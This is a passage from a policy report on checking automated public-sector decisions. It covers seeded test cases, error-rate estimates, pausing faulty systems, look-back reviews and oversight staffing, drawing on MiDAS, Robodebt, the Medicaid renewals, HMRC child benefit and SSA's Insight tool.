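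To seed its checks, the housing agency could copy closed files, change a detail and mix the copies into the reviewers' normal work. It must prevent the copies from triggering payments or letters to tenants, and leave them out of the official error rate. Reviewers should know that the agency does this, but not which files are seeded. They can get the answer as soon as they finish the file.

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 seeded errors, or 60%. In the same period they check 1,000 randomly selected real cases and find 12 wrong, an observed error rate of 1.2%. If they also catch 60% of the real errors, the true rate is higher:

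true error rate = observed error rate ÷ share of seeded errors caught = 1.2% ÷ 0.6 = 2.0%

In a month with 10,000 cases, this would mean about 200 wrong decisions instead of 120. Both numbers in the calculation come from small samples. Allowing for chance in each, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 1.1% to 3.7%.

The formula assumes that reviewers never call a correct decision wrong. If they wrongly report an error in just 0.5% of correct cases, the calculation changes to:

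(1.2% − 0.5%) ÷ (60% − 0.5%) = 1.2%

The true rate would then equal the observed rate, and the correction would have made the estimate worse. A second official should therefore confirm every reported error before the agency counts it, which is not much work when there are only 12.

The seeded errors must also resemble the real ones. Suppose the 40 seeded errors and the 12 real ones fall into these types:

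| Type of error | Seeded | Caught | Found in real cases | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income differs from the tax register | 15 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Rent includes heating | 15 | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| Household member missing | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 40 | 24 | 12 | 31 |

The agency gets the last column by correcting each type separately. Reviewers caught only 4 of the 15 seeded heating errors, so the 6 they found in real cases suggest about 23. That brings the total to 31 errors in 1,000 cases, or 3.1%, compared with 2.0% when the agency uses the average for all types. But with only 15 seeded cases, the number of heating errors could plausibly be anything from about 12 to 55. The table is more useful for showing the supervisor what reviewers overlook than for producing an exact rate. Here the agency should add a question about heating to the review form.

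Ranking individual officials this way would be a mistake. With ten reviewers, each sees about four seeded cases, so the difference between catching two and catching three means very little. Officials who fear for their evaluations may also start to report anything doubtful as an error, which would cause more false alarms.

Too many seeded cases can distort the measurement. If the 1,000 real cases contain about 20 errors, adding 40 seeded errors triples the number reviewers see. Reviewers stay more alert when they find errors more often, so they may catch a larger share than they would in normal work. The agency can reduce this effect by spreading the seeded cases over a longer period, but it will wait longer for a result.

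The hardest part is choosing which errors to seed. Past mistakes are realistic, but the agency knows about them only because someone noticed them, so they are probably easier to spot than the mistakes everyone missed. Errors that officials invent will reflect what they already expect to go wrong. The agency could ask a tenants' adviser or a housing lawyer to write some of the seeded cases, since they may know of problems that its own checks have never found.

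## What should happen when a check finds an error?

When a check finds a wrong decision, the agency should first work out whether the system would make the same mistake in the next similar case. If it would, the agency has to do more than correct the file. It also has to stop making that kind of decision, find the cause, search its past decisions for everyone else affected, correct those cases, repair and test the system, and check a new sample to confirm that the repair worked. Michigan's unemployment agency took almost two years to stop a system that wrongly accused people of fraud, and two more to finish searching its past decisions. The British tax authority reacted within weeks to a fault in its child benefit checks, but by then it had stopped payments to thousands of eligible families.

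### One error or many

An official who misreads a lease late on a Friday will probably read Monday's leases correctly, but software with a wrong rule makes the same mistake whenever the same facts come up, until somebody changes the rule. Officials can also repeat errors if they share bad guidance, but software does so without exception and much faster.

Before closing a file, the reviewer should classify the error as single or systematic. At the housing agency, the reviewer could run a copy of the case through a test version of the system with a different name and address. If the result is wrong again, the supervisor treats the error as systematic until someone shows otherwise. An error caused by a smudged digit will usually disappear with a clean scan, but a lease that states the rent with heating included will produce the same overpayment every time. The test is less conclusive for a learned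 model, because a small change in layout can change its output. In that case, the reviewer should try about ten similar leases.

One heating error in the monthly sample gives only a rough idea of how many decisions are affected. Each of the 400 sampled files stands for 25 of the month's 10,000 decisions, so one error suggests about 25 in the month, but the true number could be anything from one to about 140. Searching the decision log for similar leases gives a much better answer and may take only an afternoon.

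### Who may stop the system

The EDPS checklist includes a formal "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators who suspect a systemic fault pause or halt the whole system without risking reprisals. The checklist doesn't say how strong the suspicion must be. At the housing agency, the supervisor could pause the system without asking anyone, but would need the process owner's agreement to restart it. A needless pause would take up some staff time, but if the supervisor had to wait for a committee to meet, a faulty system would make more wrong decisions every day.

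However, stopping the whole system for two weeks would send about 4,600 extra cases to officials who can complete 2,400 a month, and applicants would wait for weeks because of a fault that affected few of them. The supervisor should normally pause the smallest group of cases that is sure to contain the fault. Referring the landlord's 200 monthly leases to officials, for example, takes about eight hours a week at ten minutes each. If the fault causes wrong refusals, the system can go on granting supplements while officials take over the refusals. Stopping the whole system makes sense when nobody can tell which cases the fault affects, for example because the tax register has been sending wrong incomes.

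The threshold for pausing automated decisions should depend on the harm an error causes. One confirmed error with a repeatable cause is enough to pause decisions that cancel payments. If the error is a small overpayment, the supervisor could wait a day to learn from the log search how many people are affected. The dashboard's alarm limit is for errors with no known cause, so an agency that already knows the cause has no reason to wait for the alarm.

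People whose cases are paused also need protection. The "safe-hold" rule from GovInsider spares them any harm while they wait for an official, except in rare situations where public safety requires immediate action. For example, a licensing agency with evidence that a bus driver has lost their sight could suspend the licence first and hear the driver afterwards. Saving public money doesn't justify an exception. An agency should list the exceptions in advance and have an official review each case where one is used the same day, or managers will be tempted to treat ordinary cases as urgent.

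### Searching past decisions

A *look-back review* is a search through past decisions for every case that a discovered fault affected. The search has to be based on the cause of the fault. If the housing agency searched only for the landlord's name, it would find 300 decisions from the past six weeks but miss tenants of other landlords whose leases use the same wording. If it instead searched all stored leases for a mention of heating near the rent, it would find 900 of the period's 15,000 decisions, and officials who read them would find 420 wrong.

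The agency then needs to know what the search missed. It could draw 300 random cases from the other 14,100. If none contains the error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, so as many as 140 wrong decisions might remain. If it checked 1,500 cases and found no error, that number would fall to about 28. The review should also go back to when the fault entered the system, which may be long before anyone noticed it. For example, the lease reader may always have confused the two kinds of rent, even if the problem only became visible with the landlord's new lease.

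Finding the cause of an error involves more than finding the faulty line of code. The EDPS checklist calls for a *root-cause analysis*, a step-by-step search for the underlying reasons for a failure, which should lead to changes in the system rather than to a scapegoat. At the housing agency, the faulty lease reader went live because no test lease mentioned heating and the review form had no question about it.

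The agency can make corrections in people's favour in bulk and without an application. An official should review each correction that reduces a payment or creates a debt, since the look-back can itself contain a fault. The landlord's tenants sent in honest leases that the agency misread, so the agency should at least consider waiving repayment where the law allows. Paying arrears does not cover every loss. Someone who fell behind with the rent because of a wrong refusal may have paid late fees or lost the flat.

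### Repairing, testing and confirming

Once programmers have changed the lease reader, the agency can run last month's 10,000 cases through both versions and compare the results. If the fault affected 280 cases, about 280 outcomes should change. If 900 change, the repair has had unintended effects. This comparison takes little effort, but it can only use leases the agency already has, and the programmers may have fitted the repair to those leases.

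The agency should confirm that the repair works on new cases. If officials check 100 new leases that mention heating and find no error, they can be 95% confident that the system now gets fewer than 3% of them wrong. Until then, a person should check each of these leases before the agency pays. The agency should also recheck the reviewers' instructions, because a change in the system can make earlier training obsolete, as the EDPS notes.

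### Michigan: almost two years of automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It used fixed rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described as "logic trees" in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. When an employer's wage report conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It classified anyone who did not answer within 10 days, or 14 on paper, as having committed intentional fraud. It did the same to people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they indicated that they had not meant to mislead. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and it could seize tax refunds and wages. One claimant who had not answered faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

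Many of the conflicts came from how MiDAS calculated weekly income. It averaged a person's pay over a whole quarter and assigned that average to every week, whether or not the person had worked. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and was unemployed for the other nine would seem to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks, so their truthful reports of no income would look false. When the agency reviewed cases that staff had also handled, this practice accounted for 72% of the reversals in the first 14,454 cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes records that point to a major problem with importing data, which meant the system often made accusations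 without all the information it needed.

People inside and outside the agency saw signs of trouble. A lawyer who headed its policy unit testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The District Court could not establish which director had received it. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But it had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so nobody could identify the cause from the total alone. In July 2015 an advocate for claimants told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped around the time MiDAS started.

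The director switched off the automatic findings in about August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. She later testified that she had not been aware of any "issues" with it. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of her and the policy head, because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

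A small random check would have exposed the fault in the first month. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed. At that rate, a random sample of ten findings would include at least six wrong ones 99% of the time. But reviewers would have had to ask whether each claimant meant to deceive, because staff who applied the same logic trees would have upheld the wrong findings.

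The look-back happened only because of a lawsuit, which the state settled by agreeing to suspend collections and review the findings. The agency completed the review in August 2017. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) records final approval of a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off.

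### Robodebt: the same arithmetic on a larger scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, also used fixed rules. It compared tax office data with the income people had reported to Centrelink and spread annual income evenly over the year, much as Michigan had spread quarterly wages. Differences often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but under pressure to meet targets, many did not do so properly.

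Staff therefore had the warning in the files on their screens. A debt based on an average should obviously be checked again if the person does seasonal work, and one payslip could show the mistake. If officials with no quota to meet had checked 50 random debts against payslips, they would probably have found the mistake early. Instead, the scheme continued for about three years.

### Medicaid: eligible children dropped with their parents

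Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, went three years without ending people's coverage during the pandemic. When states resumed their reviews in spring 2023, many used computer programs for the first step, as PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people* explains. These rule-based programs checked existing data and automatically renewed people who clearly still qualified.

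Federal rules require states to check each person's Medicaid eligibility separately, but many state systems checked whole households. If the data did not settle one parent's eligibility, the state sent forms to the whole family and ended everyone's coverage if no form came back. KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* notes that the people who lost coverage despite sufficient data were most often children, whose income limits are generally higher than adults'.

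The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to all states on 30 August 2023, telling them to check whether they had the fault. By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported it. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. A later federal estimate, cited in GAO's *Medicaid* (2024), put the number of eligible people who had lost coverage at about 420,000.

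Three weeks is fast for a correction across so many systems. CMS also had leverage, since states that refused risked losing extra federal funding, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. The order was narrow. States had to stop dropping the affected people for missing paperwork, unless they could ensure that no eligible person would lose coverage because of the fault. They could keep renewing coverage for others.

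The fault was much older than the letter. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *GAO releases report on federal oversight and the unwinding* (2024) points out that the renewal rules had been in force for more than a decade, and GAO found that CMS had previously failed to detect that states were breaking them. Tests using only single adults would have missed the fault, but one invented family would have been enough to find it before launch, if the child clearly qualified, the parent's income was unclear and nobody replied to the form.

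### British child benefit: a missing check and a rise in calls

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to around 6.9 million families. In 2025 it used flight data from the Home Office to look for claimants who had moved abroad. HMRC says this was not automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments. But the matching followed fixed criteria and staff treated thousands of matches the same way, so a single fault could affect many claimants, much as it could in software.

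The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains what went wrong. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. For the larger rollout in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff, considered the payroll check too hard for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, a change HMRC had not planned and didn't notice at first because the share of claimants with a match stayed about the same.

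Some of the people whose payments stopped had cancelled their trip, or had flown out and come home by ferry. Others had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims. Calls from claimants gave the earliest sign of trouble in the figures:

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 4% |
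| 22 September | 2,520 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 16% |

HMRC expected more calls as it sent more letters, and the share had already reached 10% in August, when there were few enquiries. The 13% was therefore a weak signal, but it justified reading some files. A simplified payroll check later cleared 22% of all the claims, so if HMRC had compared 50 suspended claims with payroll records in early October, it would have found about 11 that it should not have suspended. Pausing then would have spared about 14,000 claimants a suspension, and more than 8,000 of them were eligible if they resembled the rest.

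HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It then ran the payroll check on every open case and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments without the claimants having to do anything. Other claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone, which was quick but probably let some ineligible people through, as the National Audit Office observes.

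The results also show why an agency should be careful with early figures from a look-back. In a September 2026 letter to Parliament, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible. The share had reached 41% by February and was 39% in July, when about 14,400 claimants had proved eligible and 9,300 had not. Eligible people answer quickly, while many ineligible people never reply, so their cases stay open until a deadline passes. Marks compares the 39% with "almost half" among the first 650 cases closed after HMRC restarted the work. That comparison came too early, because HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by then.

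The restart in March 2026 was more careful than the first launch. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first, had a separate team check the handling of every case, and put the payroll check back at the start. It also stopped suspending payments with the first letter, so claimants now have at least a month to reply before their money stops.

Around 14,400 eligible claimants had their payments stopped, and a month's notice would have given many of them time to reply first. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC document's argument that suspending first protects public funds and prompts people to get in touch. But a month's delay puts little money at risk. At £27.05 a week for a first child, paying 9,300 ineligible families for four more weeks would cost about £1 million, or £1.7 million if each had two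 children, and HMRC could try to recover it. By comparison, HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The new process still suspends payments to people who don't answer, so it keeps most of the pressure to respond.

### What appeals and complaints add

An agency can use random samples to estimate how often it is wrong, but appeals and complaints come from people who know facts that the file may not contain. In the first 14,454 staff-handled cases that Michigan reviewed in 2017, the agency made 15% of its reversals after contacting claimants and getting new information. A reviewer with only the file might have upheld the original findings in those cases. Appeals can also come from the 9,600 of the month's 10,000 decisions that were not sampled, so they sometimes reveal a fault in a group too small for the sample to pick up.

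How many people appeal is a poor measure of quality, and Michigan has unusually good evidence of this because it went back to the people who had stayed silent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period were resolved through appeals, about 7% of the total. It then reviewed the 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed:

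| How the agency first decided | Cases without an appeal | Reversed in the look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85%, or about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44%, or about 9,900 |
| Both | 62,784 | 70%, or about 44,100 |

An official who took silence as agreement would have counted all 62,784 findings as correct. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so the accusation and the penalty were wrong even if the person did owe the money. The lower figure for cases with an investigator suggests that people caught some errors, but the investigators may also have received different kinds of cases.

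People had many reasons not to appeal that were unrelated to whether the decision was right. Many learned of the finding only after the 30-day deadline because the agency failed to notify them properly, and the agency didn't mention in its notices that people could appeal late for good cause. Others had left the benefit system and no longer read its messages.

The state auditor found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the appeals that were filed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This doesn't mean the system was wrong in 92% of all cases, but an agency that loses nine appeals out of ten should pause the decisions and read a random sample of them that week.

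Informal contact can reveal more than formal complaints. At HMRC, calls rose while complaints about child benefit did not. HMRC cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a sign of how claimants had fared. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, but claimants had to show financial loss or distress to qualify, and most people whose payments have resumed will not fill in more paperwork.

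After each successful appeal, the housing agency should record the reason and search the log for similar cases. It should count decisions it withdraws before a hearing as reversals, because otherwise the statistics will omit its worst cases. Each quarter, it could also telephone 100 randomly chosen people who received a refusal or cancellation and did nothing. If 20 of them never saw the letter, the agency has found a fault that neither its appeals nor its file checks would have shown.

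## What skills, authority and staff does the work need?

Checking automated decisions requires people who can decide a case themselves, people who understand samples and data, and someone with the authority to stop the system. One supervisor can do part of this work, but tracing a software fault usually takes a specialist, and an independent second review has to be done by someone else. At the housing agency, a thorough check of 8,000 decisions a year would occupy about five reviewers, and the whole job would take seven or eight people in total. Some agencies that plan to use more AI have been losing staff with these skills.

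### Four tasks

The heating error shows how the work divides. A reviewer has to know the rule on heating and notice that the lease breaks it. An analyst has to see that rents jumped at one landlord and work out how many files to check. An engineer has to trace the wrong figure back through the decision log to the lease reader. Someone also has to order a pause, which requires authority more than technical skill.

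The EDPS checklist calls for a competency matrix, a list of the abilities an agency looks for in each role. The housing agency's could look like this:

| Task | Skill | How to test a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Re-deciding a case | Housing law and casework | Hand over a lease that mentions heating on page 4 and ask for the correct rent |
| Reading indicators and drawing samples | Statistics | Describe a sample with 20 errors in 100 of the 200 self-employed cases and 5 in 300 of the 9,800 others, and ask for the overall error rate |
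| Tracing a fault | Data and software | Show ten wrong decisions from the log and ask what they have in common and which other cases to search |
| Ordering a change or a stop | Authority | No test; the agency has to grant it in writing |

A good caseworker can learn enough statistics to draw a monthly sample and calculate a margin of error. A candidate who answers the second question with 6.25% has forgotten to weight the two groups, which a colleague can explain in an afternoon, while housing law takes far longer to learn. The supervisor can therefore be a former caseworker who reads the dashboard, has the authority to pause decisions, and gets a statistician's help for a few days a year when the agency redesigns its samples.

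Fault tracing is harder to combine with the other tasks. If the system applies fixed rules, a caseworker who can read the rule may well spot that it misstates the law. A learned model contains no such rule, so someone has to feed it altered leases, compare the results and examine its training data. Even if a contractor does this, the agency needs an employee who can tell whether the contractor's explanation makes sense.

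A small agency will have to give several tasks to one person, but the programmer who wrote a rule should not be the only one to test it. Someone who misread the statute when writing the rule will probably misread it again when testing.

### Lawyers who could program

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) tried to combine legal and technical skill in the same people. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the SSA's appeals office built Insight, a program that checks written disability decisions for about 30 quality issues. Kurt Glaze devised Insight and another of the paper's four authors helped to run the office, so the account is well informed but not independent.

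People make all of SSA's disability decisions on the merits. Insight reads the text of a decision, fetches data about the claimant from the case system, and applies fixed rules and learned models. For example, if a draft cites a regulation for people of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth against that age. The official sees a warning and decides what to do about it.

Members of the appeals body first did the legal groundwork by mapping SSA's policy onto a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Staff, who had mostly written free text, then recorded their analysis of each case in an electronic form that followed the tree. This let the office count which errors occurred in which hearing offices. It found that nearly all of them were inadvertent, probably because officials had adopted shortcuts that usually, but not always, gave an acceptable result.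 While it still had little or no AI, the office responded with training material and hundreds of changes to its procedural manual.

"Blended expertise", as Glaze and colleagues call it, began as a way around a hiring rule. The SSA office could hire only attorneys, so it looked for attorneys with a background in statistics, mathematics, econometrics, computer science or adult education. These attorneys decided cases like their colleagues while also developing ideas for tools. Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015. The office also borrowed data scientists from elsewhere in SSA.

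According to Glaze and colleagues, people with both legal and technical skills speed up the work because they can judge whether an idea fits the law and then build a first version themselves. In most agencies, the technical team has never decided a case and has to learn the law from people who don't know what is technically possible. The lawyers also labelled the examples used to train the models, which was laborious and required them to recognise legal errors in decisions. But SSA still needed engineers. Professional developers and contractors spent several years turning Glaze's prototype into a system for thousands of users, at a cost of millions of dollars.

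The office had asked for extra staff early on and been refused, so it freed up time among its existing employees. It set numerical productivity standards for 12 kinds of work and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Cases completed per employee rose from 94 in the 2009 fiscal year to 161 in 2017. Eventually the office could assign about 6% of its staff to exploratory data projects. An agency that copies this should be careful, because the targets that freed time for the analysts could also have pushed everyone else to hurry, and a count of completed cases doesn't show whether they were decided correctly.

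The office never created a good career path for staff who combine legal and technical skills. SSA ties promotion to narrow job descriptions, so a lawyer who built a valuable tool could have to leave that work to be promoted. Glaze and colleagues recommend more open-ended job descriptions. Without them, an agency will probably lose the best of these staff to employers that have roles for people with both skills.

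The office studied whether Insight improved decisions, using about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts had access to the tool. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Judges and other senior officials sent back 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been keener to try it. Randomly assigning cases, as Engstrom and Ho proposed for this program, would have settled the question.

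The inspector general also found that the appeals office had not asked SSA's policy department whether the warnings reflected policy correctly. The office stopped tracking how well Insight worked after the first five months, because updating the reports by hand took too many staff. The inspector general could not determine whether Insight had improved drafts at the hearing offices. SSA agreed to develop measures and have the policy department review the warnings, but three years later Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations as limited. The case is good evidence that people with both legal and technical skills can build a tool that colleagues will use, but much weaker evidence that claimants got more accurate decisions.

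### How many people?

The housing agency decides 120,000 cases a year automatically. Officials would need 6,000 hours to spend three minutes on each case, or to review 8,000 randomly chosen cases for 45 minutes each. At 1,500 working hours per person a year, either plan takes four reviewers.

The 1,500 hours allow for holidays, illness, meetings and training. In US federal staffing figures, a full-time year is 2,080 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). An agency that divided 6,000 hours by 2,080 would hire three people, who would complete about 6,000 reviews a year instead of 8,000.

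In three minutes an official can see whether the amounts look normal, but cannot read a lease to the end. Even so, an agency that only wanted to correct individual files might do better by skimming every case than by reviewing a sample thoroughly. At an error rate of 2%, the year's decisions contain 2,400 errors and the sample contains 160. If thorough reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the sample, they correct 120 files. Officials who skim every case would match that by catching just 5% of the errors.

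The thorough review is worth more because it gives the agency a monthly error rate to within about one percentage point. It can also uncover a fault such as the heating error, which then leads the agency to hundreds of other files. Skimming would mostly find errors visible on the screen, and nobody could work out the true error rate from them.

If a second official independently reviews 20% of the sample, that adds 1,600 reviews, or 1,200 hours. The total is now 7,200 hours, or 4.8 reviewers. This still leaves out a good deal of work. The hours in the last four rows of this table are rough assumptions:

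| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 8,000 files × 45 minutes | 6,000 |
| Second review | 1,600 files × 45 minutes | 1,200 |
| Seeded cases | 320 files × 30 minutes to prepare and 45 to review | 400 |
| Two look-back reviews | 2,400 files each × 10 minutes | 800 |
| AI supervisor | One person | 1,500 |
| Analyst and engineer | Half a person each | 1,500 |
| All | | 11,400, or 7.6 people |

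Even this excludes the 30,000 referred cases a year, which are ordinary casework, and the time that programmers need to repair faults.

By comparison, approving every case at ten minutes each would take about 13 people working the same hours. Supervising the flow takes fewer staff, but the saving may be smaller than a minister has been promised. The main way to reduce the staff needed is to check fewer files. If the agency needs a margin of error of one percentage point only for quarterly results, about 250 files a month are enough, and the first review takes 1.5 people instead of four.

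Small agencies need more reviewers relative to the number of decisions they make. An agency with 500 automatic decisions a month needs about 300 reviews a month for the same monthly precision, which takes 1.8 people for only 6,000 decisions a year. An annual figure would be more sensible, since it takes about 670 reviews a year and a third of one person's time. Several small agencies could also share an engineer, but they can share reviewers only if they apply the same law.

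### Authority that people can safely use

Polish job advisers had the power to change the computer's result, but some of their managers discouraged or forbade it. Under the EDPS checklist, agencies should therefore state in the job description that the overseer can override the system. They should also document how to resolve a disagreement between two overseers, or between an overseer and a high-confidence system output, including a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a decision by senior management.

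Suppose the housing agency's supervisor wants to refer every lease in an older format to officials, and the process owner considers this excessive. A sensible rule would keep automated decisions on those leases paused until the head of the agency decides, within two working days, and would require both sides to put their reasons in writing. The written record protects the supervisor if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It also keeps warnings from getting lost, as the lawyer's advice against the fraud rules did in Michigan.

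Managers should judge a supervisor's decision to pause the system by what the supervisor could have known at the time. If they count only the pauses that proved unnecessary, the supervisor will learn to wait for certainty, and by then the system may have made thousands more decisions. Someone other than the process owner, such as the head of legal affairs, could write the supervisor's appraisal. The process owner answers for cost and speed, so a supervisor whose promotion depends on the process owner has a personal reason to leave the system running.

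The person who receives the call to stop a system also needs to understand that system. The checklist includes refresher training on oversight for top management, which agencies could easily overlook because senior managers rarely use the system themselves.

### Training on real failures

The AI Act will require competent, trained overseers but does not specify what their training should contain. Under the more specific EDPS checklist, new staff learn what the system can and cannot do, including how it might fail, and practise on scenarios built from known failures.

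At the housing agency, a trainee could receive ten old files without being told which are wrong. One is a lease with heating included, and another dates from a day when the connection to the tax register was down. The trainee decides each case, compares the answers with the system's, and searches the log for similar cases. The exercise ends with a mock pause, in which the trainee chooses which cases to refer, estimates the extra work and telephones the person who must be told. The agency would then find any missing telephone numbers or access rights before a real fault occurs.

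Such exercises teach people to recognise past failures, and the next failure may look different. Seeded cases written by outsiders can partly make up for this.

### A limit on files per day

The checklist also calls for a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. At 45 minutes per file, a reviewer with a seven-hour day can complete nine files.

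The number of files per reviewer should be a maximum. SSA's productivity standards set a minimum, which has the opposite effect when there is too much to do. If two of the housing agency's four reviewers fall ill, a maximum forces the manager to halve the sample openly, so the larger margin of error is visible to everyone. Without a maximum, the remaining two might each review twice as many files and spend half as long on each. The agency would then report the same sample size, and probably a lower error rate, because hurried reviewers find fewer errors.

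An agency can also fit the check to the staff it has, but this is riskier, as HMRC's experience shows. HMRC postponed the payroll check on child benefit to suit its temporary staff, which harmed thousands of eligible families. The EDPS checklist contains no evidence on how much any of its measures helps.

### Keeping casework skill when routine cases disappear

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in a 1983 paper on automation that people who only monitor a process lose the skill they need to take it over. The same could happen in a benefits office. When software decides 80% of applications, officials see the difficult ones and no longer read ordinary leases every day, so they may forget what a normal file looks like. The agency still needs that skill to check the system, answer appeals, and decide thousands of cases by hand if it has to stop the software.

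There is little direct evidence on whether, or how quickly, officials lose casework skill. The closest cases are those where experienced staff are missing for other reasons. The Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, cites Virginia Eubanks's account of how Indiana modernised applications for Medicaid and food assistance. Online forms and a call centre replaced interviews with career caseworkers. The call centre's new employees had too little experience for the complex calls and could not keep up with millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana changed its forms, offices and staff all at once, so nobody can attribute the rise in denials to lost skill alone.

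A shortage of new experts may be a bigger problem than existing experts forgetting what they know. A new claims representative or disability examiner at SSA typically needs two years to learn the work, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. If one of the housing agency's four reviewers left each year and each replacement needed two years to learn the work, half the team would always be learners. The agency can avoid this by recruiting reviewers from the officials who decide referred cases, but those officials learned on simple files, which the software now decides.

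The EDPS checklist recommends rotating staff between tasks and periodically testing how well they decide without the system. The housing agency could do both within its existing sample. For 2,000 of the 8,000 files, reviewers would decide the whole case before seeing the system's answer. Each of the four reviewers would decide about ten such cases a week. Trainees could take some of these files, with an experienced colleague as second reviewer. This replaces some of the practice staff used to get from routine work, and it adds little to the workload because the agency would review these files anyway.

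The agency could also use the results to check whether officials' skill is declining. With 2,000 files a year, it would have a better than 80% chance of noticing if the officials' own error rate rose from 3% to 5%. For one reviewer with 500 files, the rate would have to reach about 7% for the same chance of detection, so the test works for monitoring the team but is a poor way to rank its members. The test also does not cover the most difficult cases, and officials stay skilled at those only if they also spend time on referrals.

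### The jobs that agencies advertise

Governments have begun to hire for AI oversight, mostly at senior levels. In Britain, HMRC's *Deputy Director (Head of AI Assurance)* (2026) advertises a post in the lowest band of the senior civil service. *Head of Responsible AI and Assurance* (2026), from Defra, the environment department, and the Ministry of Justice's *Head of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2025) advertise Grade 6 posts, just below that band. The Home Office's *Lead Technology Delivery Manager, AI Assurance* (2026) is for the head of the department's assurance function. The US Treasury's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Location Negotiable After Selection* (2026) covers temporary technical posts across the department.

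| Employer | Pay a year | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC | £86,000–£110,000 | Set up assurance from first idea to live service; keep one overview of AI risks and decisions |
| Defra | £67,730–£81,535 | Set assurance standards, sort uses by risk, decide who approves high-risk ones |
| Home Office | £76,117 | Turn technical and legal demands into usable rules, up to continuous monitoring |
| Treasury | $89,508–$197,200 | Set technical strategies and standards for secure and ethical AI |

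In its job advert, HMRC asks for experience in governance, assurance or risk, and in overseeing AI or similar technology. It does not ask candidates to have decided a tax or benefit case, which is reasonable for someone who coordinates specialists across a large department, but other people will have to establish whether a given family was entitled to its money. HMRC also wants assurance that "supports responsible acceleration rather than unnecessary delay". The role includes taking problems to the Chief AI Officer, but the advert lists no power to stop a live system. The job is closer to designing the controls than to the AI supervisor's daily work.

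Some technical job descriptions already include fault tracing. A 2026 vacancy on USAJOBS, the US government's recruitment site, lists detecting model drift and monitoring data quality among the experience that qualifies candidates for grade 14 of the 15-grade federal scale. *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*, by OPM director Scott Kupor (2026), sets competency-based rules for the titles and grades of administrative IT posts across the federal government. A reviewer who rechecks benefit decisions does not hold an IT post, so an agency that wants one person to trace faults and recheck decisions will face the same difficulty with grades and promotion as SSA's lawyers did.

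### Fewer people for more systems

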